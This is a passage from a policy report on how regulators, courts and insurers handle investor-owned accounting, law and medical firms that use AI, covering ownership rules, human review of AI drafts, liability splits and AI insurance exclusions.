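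The PCAOB also tried to learn more about who finances audit firms. It drafted a rule that would have made firms disclose changes of ownership and significant financing, along with cyber breaches and other threats to the business. Jack Castonguay of Hofstra University supported the rule, arguing that auditors' finances stay private while elected officials generally disclose their personal finances and non-profit organizations and government bodies must disclose theirs. The PCAOB adopted a version in November 2024 but withdrew it in February 2025, before the SEC had approved it.

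### State boards and the international ethics board

Most firms that roll-ups buy have no listed clients, so their main regulators are state boards and peer reviewers. A new peer review standard includes provisions for firms in alternative practice structures, according to AICPA's *Alternative Practice Structures* (2026). When the AICPA proposed changes for these firms, it cited concerns about running two separate companies and checking that both follow the independence rules. Peer review still doesn't cover tax returns.

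The international ethics board for accountants (IESBA) writes the code on which many countries base their own. AICPA's *PEEC Open Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists private equity investment in firms, firm culture and technology among the board's recent topics. Since late 2024, the code's revised technology provisions have required accountants who plan to use a tool's output to consider whether doing so is appropriate, for instance by asking how reliable the tool is and whether they understand it well enough. This duty applies to tax work as well as audits, so it is broader than the audit standards. But it falls on the accountant, and an accountant in an acquired firm may have no other tool to choose.

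State boards are slower to act because many want to see the AICPA's final rules before changing their own. In 2025 they set up a joint task force on outside investors. Oklahoma's board began asking firms about their owners and how they protected their CPAs from outside pressure. Virginia's board planned to review its licensing and independence requirements.

Oregon's board, which had the most ambitious plan, discussed extending its oversight to investor-backed companies that have "significant influence" over a CPA firm, and hoped to have the changes ready for the 2026 legislative session. When investigating a poor audit, the board could then question the company that set the staffing and supplied the software, as well as the partner who signed the audit. But a rule based on influence over a licensed firm would not cover a tax group that has no stake in such a firm and no agreement with one,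 however many CPAs the group employs.

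## What legal and medical licensing rules let an acquirer decide

An acquirer has less freedom in law and medicine than in tax preparation, because most of what law firms and medical practices sell requires a licence. American states generally reserve drafting a client's contract or diagnosing an illness for licensed professionals, so an investor can't move that work into an unlicensed company the way an accounting group does with tax returns. The investor can still own the company that supplies the software, the support staff and the budget. Since 2025 several states have limited what that company may decide, and Oregon and California now bar investors from setting how quickly many doctors see patients.

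### What American lawyers must own and supervise

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of professional conduct, and each state adopts its own version. Rule 5.4, which the ABA adopted in 1983, bars lawyers from sharing legal fees with non-lawyers and bars non-lawyers from owning law firms. Most states follow it, according to APRL (2024), an association of lawyers who specialize in professional ethics. Under the version the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes, a lawyer can't practise in a for-profit company if a non-lawyer owns any interest in it, even a small passive one, serves as a director or officer, or has the right to control a lawyer's professional judgement.

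Two other model rules deal with supervision. Rule 5.1 requires the lawyers who manage a firm to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers follow the rules of conduct, and Rule 5.3 extends this to assistants and outside contractors. A supervising lawyer is also responsible for someone else's breach if she ordered or knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. If a company's software sends one lawyer 60 draft contracts a day, the state bar can ask whether she made reasonable efforts to check them, but it generally has no power to discipline the company.

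The ABA applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. How closely a lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read every contract in a large batch. The opinion sets no minimum sample size. A lawyer who finds no mistakes in 20 contracts can be 95 percent confident only that the tool gets fewer than about 14 percent of contracts wrong.

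The opinion also affects how a legal roll-up could make money. Lawyers who bill by the hour can charge only for the time they spend, so faster drafting lowers the bill. A fixed fee lets the firm keep more of the saving, but the ABA warns that leaving the fee unchanged may be unreasonable if AI does most of the work. Lawyers also need a client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from it. A firm using a legal version of Tax AI that learned from lawyers' corrections would probably need that consent from each client.

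### The MSO and its fee

DLA Piper (2026) describes two ways for private investors to put money into law firms: the management services organization (MSO) and the alternative business structure, a law firm that non-lawyers may partly own. Only a few places allow alternative business structures. Norm Law, an AI-based firm that serves financial companies, has a structure that resembles the MSO model. Bloomberg Government's *Former Sidley Leader Embraces 'Future,' Joining AI Law Firm* reports that AI agents write the firm's first drafts and lawyers review them. The investment firm Blackstone put $50 million into Norm Ai, the affiliated company that makes the agents.

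In February 2025 a Texas ethics committee issued an opinion on law firms' arrangements with management services organizations (MSOs). *Law Firm MSOs and Legal Ethics Regulations* (Rich, Porte and Brahin, 2025) calls it one of the first opinions to address these arrangements directly. According to the *Law Firm Structure & Regulation Heat Map* from Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises on such deals, an MSO in Texas can't supervise lawyers or see confidential client information. It must charge a flat fee or its costs plus a margin, not a percentage of the firm's revenue.

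The ban on percentage fees removes an MSO's strong incentive to push cases through quickly, but not its incentive to cut staff. Suppose a law firm earns $10 million a year and its MSO costs $3 million to run. If the MSO receives 35 percent of revenue, it earns $350,000 from every extra $1 million the lawyers bring in. Under a flat fee of $3.5 million, it gains nothing from extra revenue but, as in accounting, keeps whatever it saves on staff, including any paralegals who used to check the lawyers' citations.

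Two states went further in 2026. Colorado banned MSO fees tied to a law firm's revenue, profits or case outcomes. Illinois passed a broader law covering firms with less than $300 million in annual revenue and firms that rely on contingency fees (a share of what the client wins). An MSO there can't control staffing decisions or client records, and the law firm must tell its clients about the MSO. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0801* defines "allied legal staff" to include paralegals, which suggests that lawmakers were also thinking about the jobs of non-lawyers.

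The Illinois law bans even indirect fee splitting, which according to Holland & Knight means any fee paid out of a law firm's revenues. Read literally, that could cover almost every bill a law firm pays. Holland & Knight (2026) complains that the standards create uncertainty for routine suppliers. Holland & Knight has a commercial interest, but the complaint looks fair, since a seller of drafting software can hardly tell from this wording whether it may charge per case.

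Business decisions are hard to separate from legal ones. Lev Breydo, a law professor at William & Mary, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Private Equity Is Coming for Law Firms—and the Rules Aren’t Ready* (2026) that medical MSOs gradually gained control over professional decisions through staffing, scheduling, intake systems and tools for raising revenue. Each step looked like an ordinary business function. In law, an MSO could build an AI intake tool that scores prospective clients by expected profit. The lawyers would still formally choose their cases, but they might never see the people the tool ranked last.

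There has been almost no enforcement against investors so far. Breydo wrote in April 2026 that no court had decided where permissible management ends and control begins. Holland & Knight cites one Mississippi bankruptcy case that came close to addressing the question. The judge in that case found no illegal fee sharing and compared the MSO to any other outside vendor. Illinois may produce more cases, because its law allows private lawsuits as well as discipline by the state's attorney regulator.

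### Arizona licenses the company

Arizona dropped its ownership ban in 2020 and licenses alternative business structures. Eudia, General Catalyst's example of AI in law, used this route. The Arizona Supreme Court approved Eudia's law firm, Eudia Counsel, in June 2025, according to a news report on Eudia's website.

Arizona's licence changes who may own the firm but not who may practise law, according to the State Bar of Arizona's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The firm must employ at least one active member of the Arizona bar to supervise its legal work, under a rule quoted in full on 2Civility, a website about legal professionalism. The rule doesn't require more supervisors as the amount of work grows, so one lawyer could in principle supervise ten drafts a week or a thousand.

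Arizona's main advantage is that it can question the company before work begins. Under the Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-31* (2026), a committee must check whether an applicant has policies that protect its lawyers' independence and maintain "proper standards of work". The order also requires each licence to benefit people in Arizona at least in part, which makes it harder to use the state only as a base for a national business.

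The conditions on individual licences mostly concern paperwork. In the Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2025-92* (2025), the committee recommended that PDH Law have its compliance lawyer audit its policies and procedures twice a year and keep a written report. Such an audit could confirm that a firm has a policy of reviewing AI drafts without anyone checking a reviewed draft. The state also has stronger powers under rules the court issued in 2020, which allow official audits and corrective plans, and a judge can treat defiance as contempt. Similar powers would help an accountancy board that wanted to question an acquirer about its staffing.

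### England's AI law firm

England and Wales have allowed non-lawyers to own law firms for more than a decade. In March 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) licensed Garfield.Law, the first firm it authorized to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. It charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal demand, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

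The SRA spent eight months on Garfield's application. The firm agreed to closer oversight of claims during its launch. It must carry insurance, and named solicitors answer for everything the system produces. The system can't propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it, and it can't take any step without the client's approval. The Law Gazette reported these two limits as conditions set by the regulator, but Garfield's entry in the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists only general conditions, none specific to AI. The limits may therefore be based on what the firm told the SRA, and it is unclear whether Garfield would need permission to change them.

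Garfield's founder, the litigator Philip Young, began by checking every document himself and planned to move to sampling once he trusted the results. Months later Young, a solicitor, was still checking each one, and he said he would recruit more solicitors if there were too many for him to check (Legal Futures, *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*). By April 2026 he was telling Thomas (2026, *Future of law*) that lawyers rarely needed to adjust Garfield's work and that their checks could soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

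He could be right, but reviewers also make few corrections when they have stopped noticing errors, and only a test, such as planting errors, would show which explanation is correct. There is little public evidence on the quality of Garfield's work. In a television test, a supervisor compared documents by Garfield and a trainee without knowing who had written which. The supervisor preferred the trainee's because they contained more information, though they cost £1,080 and Garfield's cost £120. *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (Owens, 2026) reports that Garfield won a £7,000 case at trial in May 2026 against a side with a solicitor and a barrister. A junior human advocate appeared for Garfield's client.

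English law also reserves less work for licensed lawyers than American law does. Young notes that sending a demand letter before a claim isn't part of conducting litigation, and that 70 to 80 percent of such letters lead to payment or a settlement. Garfield could therefore do much of its business without a licence, as with tax preparation. A solicitor's duties still apply because Garfield chose to be a regulated firm.

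In March 2026, the Court of Appeal made it easier to delegate work that does need a licence. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, it held that unlicensed staff can carry out litigation tasks if a licensed person stays responsible for those tasks, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks* explains. The SRA then rewrote its guidance on supervision. The judgment concerned people, and Young argues that software, which is not a person in law, can't conduct litigation at all.

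The SRA's *Effective supervision* comes closer than any American rule for lawyers to describing how much work a supervisor should see. A supervisor should know what is happening in each matter or check "a meaningful sample". The sample can be small for routine, low-risk work, but it should include work that the junior person did not ask the supervisor to look at. A supervisor who only answers questions will miss the errors nobody suspected. AI output also needs "appropriate human review", which the SRA leaves each firm to define.

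The guidance gives no minimum percentage, but one example sets a rough lower limit. The SRA would not accept a solicitor with a full caseload who reviewed the work of ten paralegals only every few months, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. In another fictional example, which could easily describe faulty software, a property firm's paralegals use a template to advise buyers about their leases. The developer changes its standard terms, and the advice stays wrong for more than five years because nobody reads the leases or samples the letters.

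The SRA has started to enforce its rules on AI, mostly after mistakes reached a court. It received 42 reports of possible misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Solicitors Journal's *SRA cautions on AI use in law*, and is still investigating false citations, poor supervision and breaches of confidentiality. Senior judges made some of the reports and solicitors reported themselves in others, according to the SRA's August warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). If a demand letter contained a wrong figure and the debtor simply paid it, the error would be unlikely to appear in these reports.

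### Medicine and the friendly physician

Many American states ban the corporate practice of medicine, so a company owned by non-physicians can't practise medicine or, in the stricter states, employ doctors to do so. Investors work around the ban with a management services organization (MSO) and a cooperative doctor, often called a friendly physician.

Suppose Dr. Lee owns all of a practice on paper. She also works for the management services organization (MSO), and a contract lets the MSO transfer her shares to another doctor for a token sum. The practice collects $20 million a year, pays its clinicians $12 million and owes the MSO a fee of $8 million, which leaves no profit. Dr. Lee has the legal right to reject the MSO's schedule, but the MSO can replace her if she does.

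Licensing boards have seldom challenged these arrangements, and some enforcement has come from insurers. In a case that New York's highest court decided in 2019, a jury had found that non-physicians controlled a radiology practice that Dr. Andrew Carothers owned on paper. The court held that insurers could refuse to pay the practice's bills. That penalty is severe, but it depended on insurers uncovering the control, which they had a financial reason to do.

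Oregon's SB 951, which became law in June 2025, directly restricts this structure. An MSO and the people who run it generally can't own a majority of a practice the MSO manages, so someone like Dr. Lee can no longer hold the shares on its behalf. The law also denies the MSO the final say over hiring and firing doctors, their pay and schedules, clinical staffing levels, clinical standards, and the time a doctor may spend with a patient. Similar choices determine the depth of review in an accounting firm. Oregon exempts some providers, including hospitals and certain telemedicine companies, and MSOs that existed before the law have until 2029 to comply, so its effects on care will take years to measure.

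California's SB 351, in force since January 2026, still allows the friendly-physician arrangement but restricts what private equity groups and hedge funds can do. They can't set a doctor's hours or the number of patients she sees in a given period, choose diagnostic tests, control billing codes, or approve the selection of medical equipment. It is unclear whether the equipment rule would cover AI software that reads scans or drafts notes. The state's attorney general can ask a court to stop violations, so enforcement doesn't depend on a doctor suing the company that pays her.

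Both laws limit an MSO's orders more easily than the defaults it sets. An MSO could supply scheduling software that defaults to 12-minute appointments. The practice would have the final say over appointment length, as Oregon requires, but might never change the setting if longer appointments left too little money to pay the MSO's fee.

From January 2027, Illinois will require advance notice of more healthcare transactions, including some that involve private equity owners of management services organizations (MSOs), according to Dykema's *Illinois Expands Governmental Oversight on Private Equity Investments in Healthcare* (2026). The state's attorney general must receive the notice at least 30 days before closing. The state at least learns from these notices who owns what, which some accountancy boards still don't know.

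California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates the human decision. A health insurer's AI can't deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial would be hard to reconcile with that duty, if the law covered those claims. But the law sets no minimum time, so a regulator would have to argue about whether 30 seconds was enough.

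Utah has tried removing the doctor's approval from some prescription renewals. Its AI policy office can relax state rules for a company that agrees to a supervised trial, and in January 2026 it announced one with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The trial excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Under the initial terms, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before patients received them. After that, the system could renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one.

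If the physicians found no serious errors in the first 250 renewals, the true rate for that class would probably be below about 1.2 percent. That limit is useful for mild errors but weak for dangerous ones, because a system that harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 78 percent chance of passing. The early renewals may also be simpler than later ones. Still, Utah asked for physicians to check a fixed number of renewals, which is more than Arizona or the ABA asks of lawyers who use AI.

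### Who may own, who may decide, who must sign

These rules catch different things, and an acquirer can comply with one kind while doing what another kind tries to prevent.

| Kind of rule | Example | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may own | ABA Rule 5.4 | A fund that buys shares in a law firm | A fund that owns the MSO and controls the firm's budget |
| Who may decide | Oregon's SB 951 | An MSO that orders ten-minute appointments | A software default or a tight budget that leads to the same appointments |
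| Who must sign | California's SB 1120 | An insurer that lets software deny care alone | A physician who approves each denial in seconds |

Ownership rules are the easiest to enforce because a regulator can check a share register, but they have the weakest connection to errors. A firm owned entirely by its lawyers can also cite invented cases in court filings. Rules about who must sign the work guarantee that regulators have someone to discipline afterwards. Rules about who makes professional decisions most directly address the cause of hurried review, but proving a breach may require contracts, messages and testimony from people whose jobs depend on the acquirer. These rules also don't prevent licensees from choosing to hurry.

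None of the ownership or AI rules described here for law firms, medical practices or insurers sets a minimum time for review. A few set related numbers, such as the requirement in English legal aid contracts for face-to-face supervision at least once a month, and the 250 renewals in Utah's trial.

American laboratories that screen cervical smears have had a much stricter rule for decades. Congress tightened the law in 1988 after reports that overworked technicians were missing cancers. Federal rules now let one person screen no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide. The laboratory must also have a second qualified person re-examine at least 10 percent of the cases each screener judged normal, where a missed cancer would otherwise go unnoticed. The re-examined cases must include some chosen at random.

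Regulators later adapted the limit to software that picks out the parts of a slide a person should look at. A slide counts as half if the person views only those parts, and as one and a half if they then examine the whole slide. Someone who never had to examine a whole slide could therefore screen up to 200 slides a day, at 2.4 minutes each. The regulators accepted that the software saves time but limited how much of that time a laboratory could use to screen more slides.

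The same limit would be harder to write for contracts or tax returns. Smears are fairly uniform, but one return can take twenty times as long as another. Requiring a random sample of approved work to be rechecked avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on how long each job should take.

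## Who pays when an error gets through

Clients probably pay for most small errors themselves, because they never notice the errors or the sums are too small to sue over. When a client makes a claim over a tax return, the investor-owned company that prepared it is most likely to pay, along with its insurer. Investors are better protected against claims over audits, but American courts have barely tested that protection.

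### How a claim reaches a payer

Suppose Tax AI records a roof repair against the wrong house and an accountant approves the return. The client later pays a penalty and a second accountant's bill for correcting the mistake. She can claim both amounts, but usually not the extra tax, because she owed it anyway. If the error made her overpay instead, she generally has three years from filing to ask for a refund, and after that the overpayment becomes part of her loss.

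In an alternative practice structure (APS), someone harmed by an error would sue the investor-owned company, which is liable for its employees' negligence. They could also sue the accountant who signed, but the company has more money. If the error is in an audit, the claim starts with the licensed audit firm and the partner who signed the opinion.

The client's contract may leave her little to collect. Accountants' engagement letters for tax work often cap the firm's liability, sometimes at the fee. With a cap of $600, a client who lost $800 would recover $600 at most, and few lawyers would take the case. Journal of Accountancy's *How risk allocation provisions can mitigate risk* advises firms on how to explain such clauses to clients, and warns them not to promise to cover a client's own losses, since that could trigger an exclusion in the firm's professional liability policy. A roll-up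 can put the same cap into the contracts of dozens of firms at once. American lawyers, by contrast, generally can't limit their malpractice liability in advance unless the client has a separate lawyer.

### What counts as careless when AI wrote the draft

To win the case, the client must show that the error happened because the accountant took less care than a reasonably competent accountant would have, and that this caused her loss.

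AI could raise that standard. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Most tug owners didn't supply such radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held these tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. An accountant who declined to run a cheap AI check for transposed digits might one day face the same argument. Courts usually defer more to professions, though, and ask expert witnesses what competent practitioners do. In *Helling v. Carey*, a well-known exception from 1974 that few courts have followed, Washington's supreme court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test that the profession didn't routinely give to people under 40.

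Better AI could also reduce how much review the law requires. In 1947 Hand suggested that people should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a ten-minute check costs $20 and always catches an error that costs the client $800. If 4 percent of drafts contain the error, the check prevents an average loss of $32 per draft, so skipping it looks careless. At 1 percent, the average loss is only $8, and skipping the check looks reasonable. Courts seldom do this arithmetic, and a professional standard may require the review anyway, but a company's lawyers could make this argument.

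AI also produces evidence of carelessness. If the software records that an accountant approved a 60-page return after 40 seconds, the client's lawyer can ask for that record. An expert is unlikely to testify that approving a return unread is competent work. Judges have already punished lawyers for filing invented citations without checking them.

The client still has to prove that a proper review would probably have caught the error. In Biro's simulation, physicians caught only about a third of the faulty drafts. If careful accountants do no better, the company can argue that the error would have escaped even a proper review. That defence would be awkward for a company whose process relies on review. The client could reply that the company was careless to use software it had not tested and to rely on a check it should have known was weak. That claim is largely untested, but it would depend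 more on the owner's choices than on one tired accountant's review during tax season.

### Whether the split protects investors

IFAC warns that private equity investors may conclude that they are legally insulated from audit failures, and may then see audit quality as less important. When an American firm puts its advisory business into a separate limited liability company, this typically protects investors and the company's directors from the audit firm's liabilities.

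The closest test of this protection began with the collapse of Mortgages Ltd., an Arizona property lender, in 2008. Investors who had lost money sued its auditor, Mayer Hoffman McCann, and CBIZ, the other company in the auditor's APS. CBIZ was then a listed company, not a private equity fund, but the structure was the same. According to the complaint, as summarized in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Facciola, et al v. Greenberg Traurig, LLP, et al* (2011), CBIZ employed all of the audit firm's audit accountants and received 85 percent of the firm's gross revenue. The investors argued that CBIZ therefore controlled the auditor, or at least ran a joint venture with it.

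The judge never decided whether the investors were right. He first dismissed the claims against the auditor, partly because the investors were not in the limited group for whom the auditor had intended its reports. With no valid claim against the auditor, the claims against CBIZ failed too. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Facciola v. Greenberg Traurig LLP* (2015), a ruling that doesn't bind later courts. Jones Day, which represented CBIZ, describes the case as a $900 million lawsuit in *CBIZ and Mayer Hoffman McCann obtain Ninth Circuit affirmance of dismissal* (2015).

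These investors lost because of a rule that protects auditors generally. They would have lost even if the audit firm had belonged entirely to its partners, so the case does not prove that the split works. A bank that had commissioned the audit to decide on a loan would have had a better chance against the auditor, and a court might then have had to decide whether CBIZ was in control.

CBIZ wrote in its annual report for 2025 that it was unlikely to bear litigation losses from its associated firms' audits, and that the staff it supplied worked under those firms' sole direction. But it also reported $651.2 million in fees from those firms, almost a quarter of its revenue, and said that a fee typically falls if the audit firm can't collect from its clients. A verdict that bankrupted the largest of those firms could therefore cost CBIZ a lot even if no court ordered it to pay. Investors in a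 tax-heavy roll-up would have less at stake, because audits bring in a smaller part of its revenue.

In other industries, courts have sometimes allowed claims against a parent company for its own conduct. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), after a refinery fire killed two workers, the Supreme Court of Illinois held that a parent could be liable if it imposed a budget strategy and directed how its subsidiary carried it out, disregarding the subsidiary's interests and causing foreseeable harm. Setting a tight budget was not enough. The case concerned deaths, and courts are more reluctant to extend liability for purely financial losses. Still, an owner that sets review times and designs the review screen is closer to the kind of parent the court described than a fund that only approves a yearly budget.

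Thrive Holdings could be exposed in this way. Srinivasan and colleagues describe it as "both an owner and operator" whose engineers work directly with the accountants. Working together helps Thrive fix the software, but it would also make it harder for Thrive to argue in court that the accountants alone controlled the work.

Tomeo (2024) notes in *Navigating a New Legal Landscape* that malpractice plaintiffs increasingly sue the companies that manage or support a medical practice as well as its doctors, arguing that the practice and its manager are really one enterprise. Tomeo writes for a law firm that defends such companies, and a rise in lawsuits doesn't show how many succeed. Courts generally respect the separation between companies unless someone has abused it, for instance by mixing their money or leaving one of them with too little to pay its debts.

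For tax and advisory work, the split gives the investor-owned company no such protection, because that company sold the service. A current lawsuit concerns a business valuation by the accounting firm Marcum, whose non-audit business CBIZ bought in 2024. In March 2026 a federal judge in Texas refused to pause the case against CBIZ and its successor company, according to *Former CFO Prevails* (2026), a statement by the plaintiff's lawyers, Brewer, Attorneys & Counselors. The ruling only lets the case continue, but it shows how a buyer can end up defending work a firm did before the purchase. Because of this risk, acquirers often make sellers promise to cover old errors.

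The fund above that company can normally lose only what it invested, though that may be hundreds of millions of dollars. IFAC's *Transaction Structure Considerations* says investors often borrow through the advisory company. Lenders with security over its assets normally get paid before clients who win a lawsuit, so this debt can leave less for those clients. The administrative services agreement can also shift the loss. It could require the investor-owned company to reimburse the audit firm for errors by leased staff or supplied software, or it could require the audit firm to reimburse the company. Audit partners who negotiate only their fee may discover later that they agreed to pay for errors made by the company's software.

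### What the AI supplier owes

The company that makes the AI usually pays little or nothing. Testudo, which arranges AI liability insurance, says suppliers of legal AI pass liability to the law firms that use it, according to Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*. Clients then don't name the supplier in negligence cases because the law firm was supposed to review the output, so human review protects the supplier as well as the client.

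Software contracts commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy and cap damages at about a year's fees. If a group pays $50,000 a year for a tool that causes $224,000 of losses, such a cap leaves the group to pay at least $174,000. The client never agreed to that cap, but many courts wouldn't let her sue the software company for negligence, because her losses are purely financial and she had no contract with it.

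Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* points out that responsibility is often harder to divide between a supplier and a business using autonomous AI than it is in a typical professional negligence case. A tax error might come from the underlying model, the code that maps figures to fields or a client's bad scan. When the owner builds the tool, as Thrive does with OpenAI, it has no ordinary supplier to blame for the mapping code. OpenAI has some exposure to a loss through its stake in Thrive Holdings. Whether it would also have to pay a share depends on contracts that neither company has published.

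### What insurers will cover

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, covers a client's losses from bad professional work. It is easy to confuse with general liability insurance, which covers injuries, damaged property and claims such as libel.

The best-documented AI exclusions are in general liability policies. A standard form available since January 2026 removes cover for injury and damage arising from generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports 2,369 such exclusions on file across 49 states by mid-2026. Large insurers including Chubb, Travelers and AIG had filed to use the form or their own version. But a wrong tax return causes no bodily injury or property damage, so these exclusions hardly affect the claims that matter most to an accounting roll-up.

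Professional policies are changing less uniformly. In May 2026 brokers told Insurance Insider US that they had seen sweeping AI exclusions on some policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities. The exclusions were not widespread, and most E&O policies still didn't mention AI. The insurer Hamilton began adding such exclusions in 2024. Berkley, another insurer, wrote an exclusion for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI, and Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that its absolute exclusions apply to E&O policies. Wording that broad could exclude almost every tax claim against a group that drafts every return with AI.

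The exclusions have probably spread since then. Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, wrote in August that insurers were rapidly adding them when E&O policies came up for renewal. A month later, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a split market with no clear standard. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh is paid to place insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover available. None of them says how many accountants' policies contain an exclusion, the figure that would matter most here.

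An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI may still lead to a dispute over coverage. Ropes & Gray notes that most general liability and technology E&O policies are written on the assumption that a person makes the decisions, and may not clearly cover a system that acts alone. An accountant's approval could help a firm argue that a person made the final decision. Some firms might therefore keep sign-off mainly to satisfy their insurer, whether or not it catches errors. Fenwick, a law firm, warns buyers of cyber and technology policies to check more than the obvious exclusions, because insurers also narrow cover by changing definitions in the basic wording.

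Insurers could become useful overseers if they charged less to firms that measured the share of errors they catch. A firm could plant 50 errors in its work and count how many its reviewers found, and an insurer could learn much more from the result than from a written policy. Insurers don't appear to be offering such discounts consistently. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* says that insurers look at a firm's AI policies, data controls and staff training, but could not confirm that AI governance was a standard or decisive test.

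### One mapping error and 280 clients

Insurers also worry about one fault causing many claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a miscalibrated inspection system that passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices.

A tax group could have the same problem. Suppose it files 7,000 returns and one mapping error affects 4 percent of them, or 280 clients. Each client faces $800 in penalties and correction costs, so the total loss is $224,000. The group has a professional liability policy that pays up to $1 million per claim after the first $25,000.

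Many policies treat claims with a common cause as one claim. The group would then pay $25,000 and the insurer $199,000. If the policy treated them as 280 separate claims, each would fall below $25,000 and the group would pay everything. Combining the claims helps the group here, but it also puts all the losses under a single limit, which matters when they are larger. At $8,000 per client, the total is $2.24 million and the insurer pays at most $1 million.

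Now suppose that 50 independent firms, each with its own software and insurance, file the same 7,000 returns, 140 each. To compare the two arrangements, assume that each system has a 10 percent chance of developing such a fault in a given year, and that each affected client has a 1 percent chance of noticing it.

| | One group with shared software | 50 firms with separate software |
|---|---|---|
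| Clients affected by one fault | 280 | 5 or 6 |
| Loss from one fault | $224,000 | About $4,500 |
| Average loss per year, all clients | $22,400 | $22,400 |
| Usual pattern | No loss in nine years out of ten | About five firms have a fault each year |
| Insurance limits | One of $1 million | 50 of $1 million each |
| Chance that at least one client notices a given fault | About 94% | About 5% |

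The average loss is the same, but the group's losses arrive together. Each of the 50 firms could easily absorb even the $8,000 version, since it would owe about $45,000. But somebody will almost certainly notice the group's fault, while most of the small firms' faults would stay hidden. After learning of the fault, the group can correct the mapping once, search its records for every affected return and file amendments, perhaps before the tax authority sends any notices. This depends on someone recognizing the first complaint as a software fault rather than one accountant's mistake.

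Separately owned firms are not fully independent, because many buy the same tax software and share its faults. Each firm still has its own insurance limits, but no common owner can search all their files.

The group also has a reason not to search for errors. American tax practitioners who learn of an error on a client's return must promptly tell the client, so finding 280 errors means telling 280 clients, each of whom might make a claim. A cynical owner might prefer to correct next year's software quietly, because if no client ever finds out, the owner avoids both the claims and the loss of clients. If the errors became known, lost clients could cost the owner more than the claims. If each client paid $1,000 a year at a 30 percent profit margin, losing all 280 would reduce annual profit by $84,000. If the business is valued at ten times profit, its value would fall by $840,000, nearly four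 times the original loss.

### Penalties, and who takes the blame

Federal law penalizes paid tax preparers directly. A preparer who understates a client's tax by taking an unreasonable position can owe $1,000 or half of what they earn from preparing that return, whichever is greater. If the conduct is wilful or reckless, the penalty rises to the greater of $5,000 or 75 percent. Preparers can also owe over $600 each time they fail to make the required checks before claiming certain credits, such as the earned income tax credit for low-paid workers. They may rely in good faith on what a client tells them, but they must ask questions if it looks wrong or incomplete.

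The employer can also owe the penalty for an unreasonable position if it had no reasonable procedures for reviewing that position, or recklessly ignored the ones it had. This is one of the few professional rules that can apply to a company that rushes its reviewers, even if the company has no accounting licence.

However, these penalties are a weak deterrent to shared faults. They don't apply to overpayments, and the tax authority examines so few individual returns that it would probably pick no more than two or three of the 280. Preparers also have a defence for an isolated mistake made in good faith. The regulations don't allow this defence when a single return has a pattern of errors, but the mapping fault puts one error on each of 280 returns, so every signer could claim that her mistake was isolated.

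Audit partners risk more, because regulators can fine them, suspend them or end their careers. After the fraud at BF Borgers, the SEC permanently barred the firm and its owner from practising before it, and they agreed to pay $14 million between them. A licensed firm can also be penalised for problems that arise from its link with an investor-owned company. The SEC once sanctioned Mayer Hoffman McCann for lacking adequate controls to detect audit clients trading in CBIZ stock. Those trades threatened the auditor's independence only because of its ties to CBIZ, but the licensed firm was responsible for catching them.

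The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a more general version of this problem the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system and its makers. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticized Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive.

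An accountant who signs tax returns could end up in a similar position. The company chooses the software, the screen and the schedule, and she has a few minutes to find an error that many careful people would miss. Clients sue whoever can pay, normally the employer and its insurer, so Elish's description doesn't fit financial liability very well. It fits professional discipline much better, because a licensing board can punish the accountant but usually not the company.

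The usual argument for personal liability is that a signer who risks her licence has a good reason to refuse unsafe work, so the company can't speed up review without persuading her. This is more convincing for an experienced audit partner than for a junior tax preparer. The law requires a licensed signature on an audit, and the owner can't easily find a replacement partner in March, whereas the company can replace the preparer with someone who has no licence. Personal liability also did not make the lawyers in the fake citation cases read what they signed.

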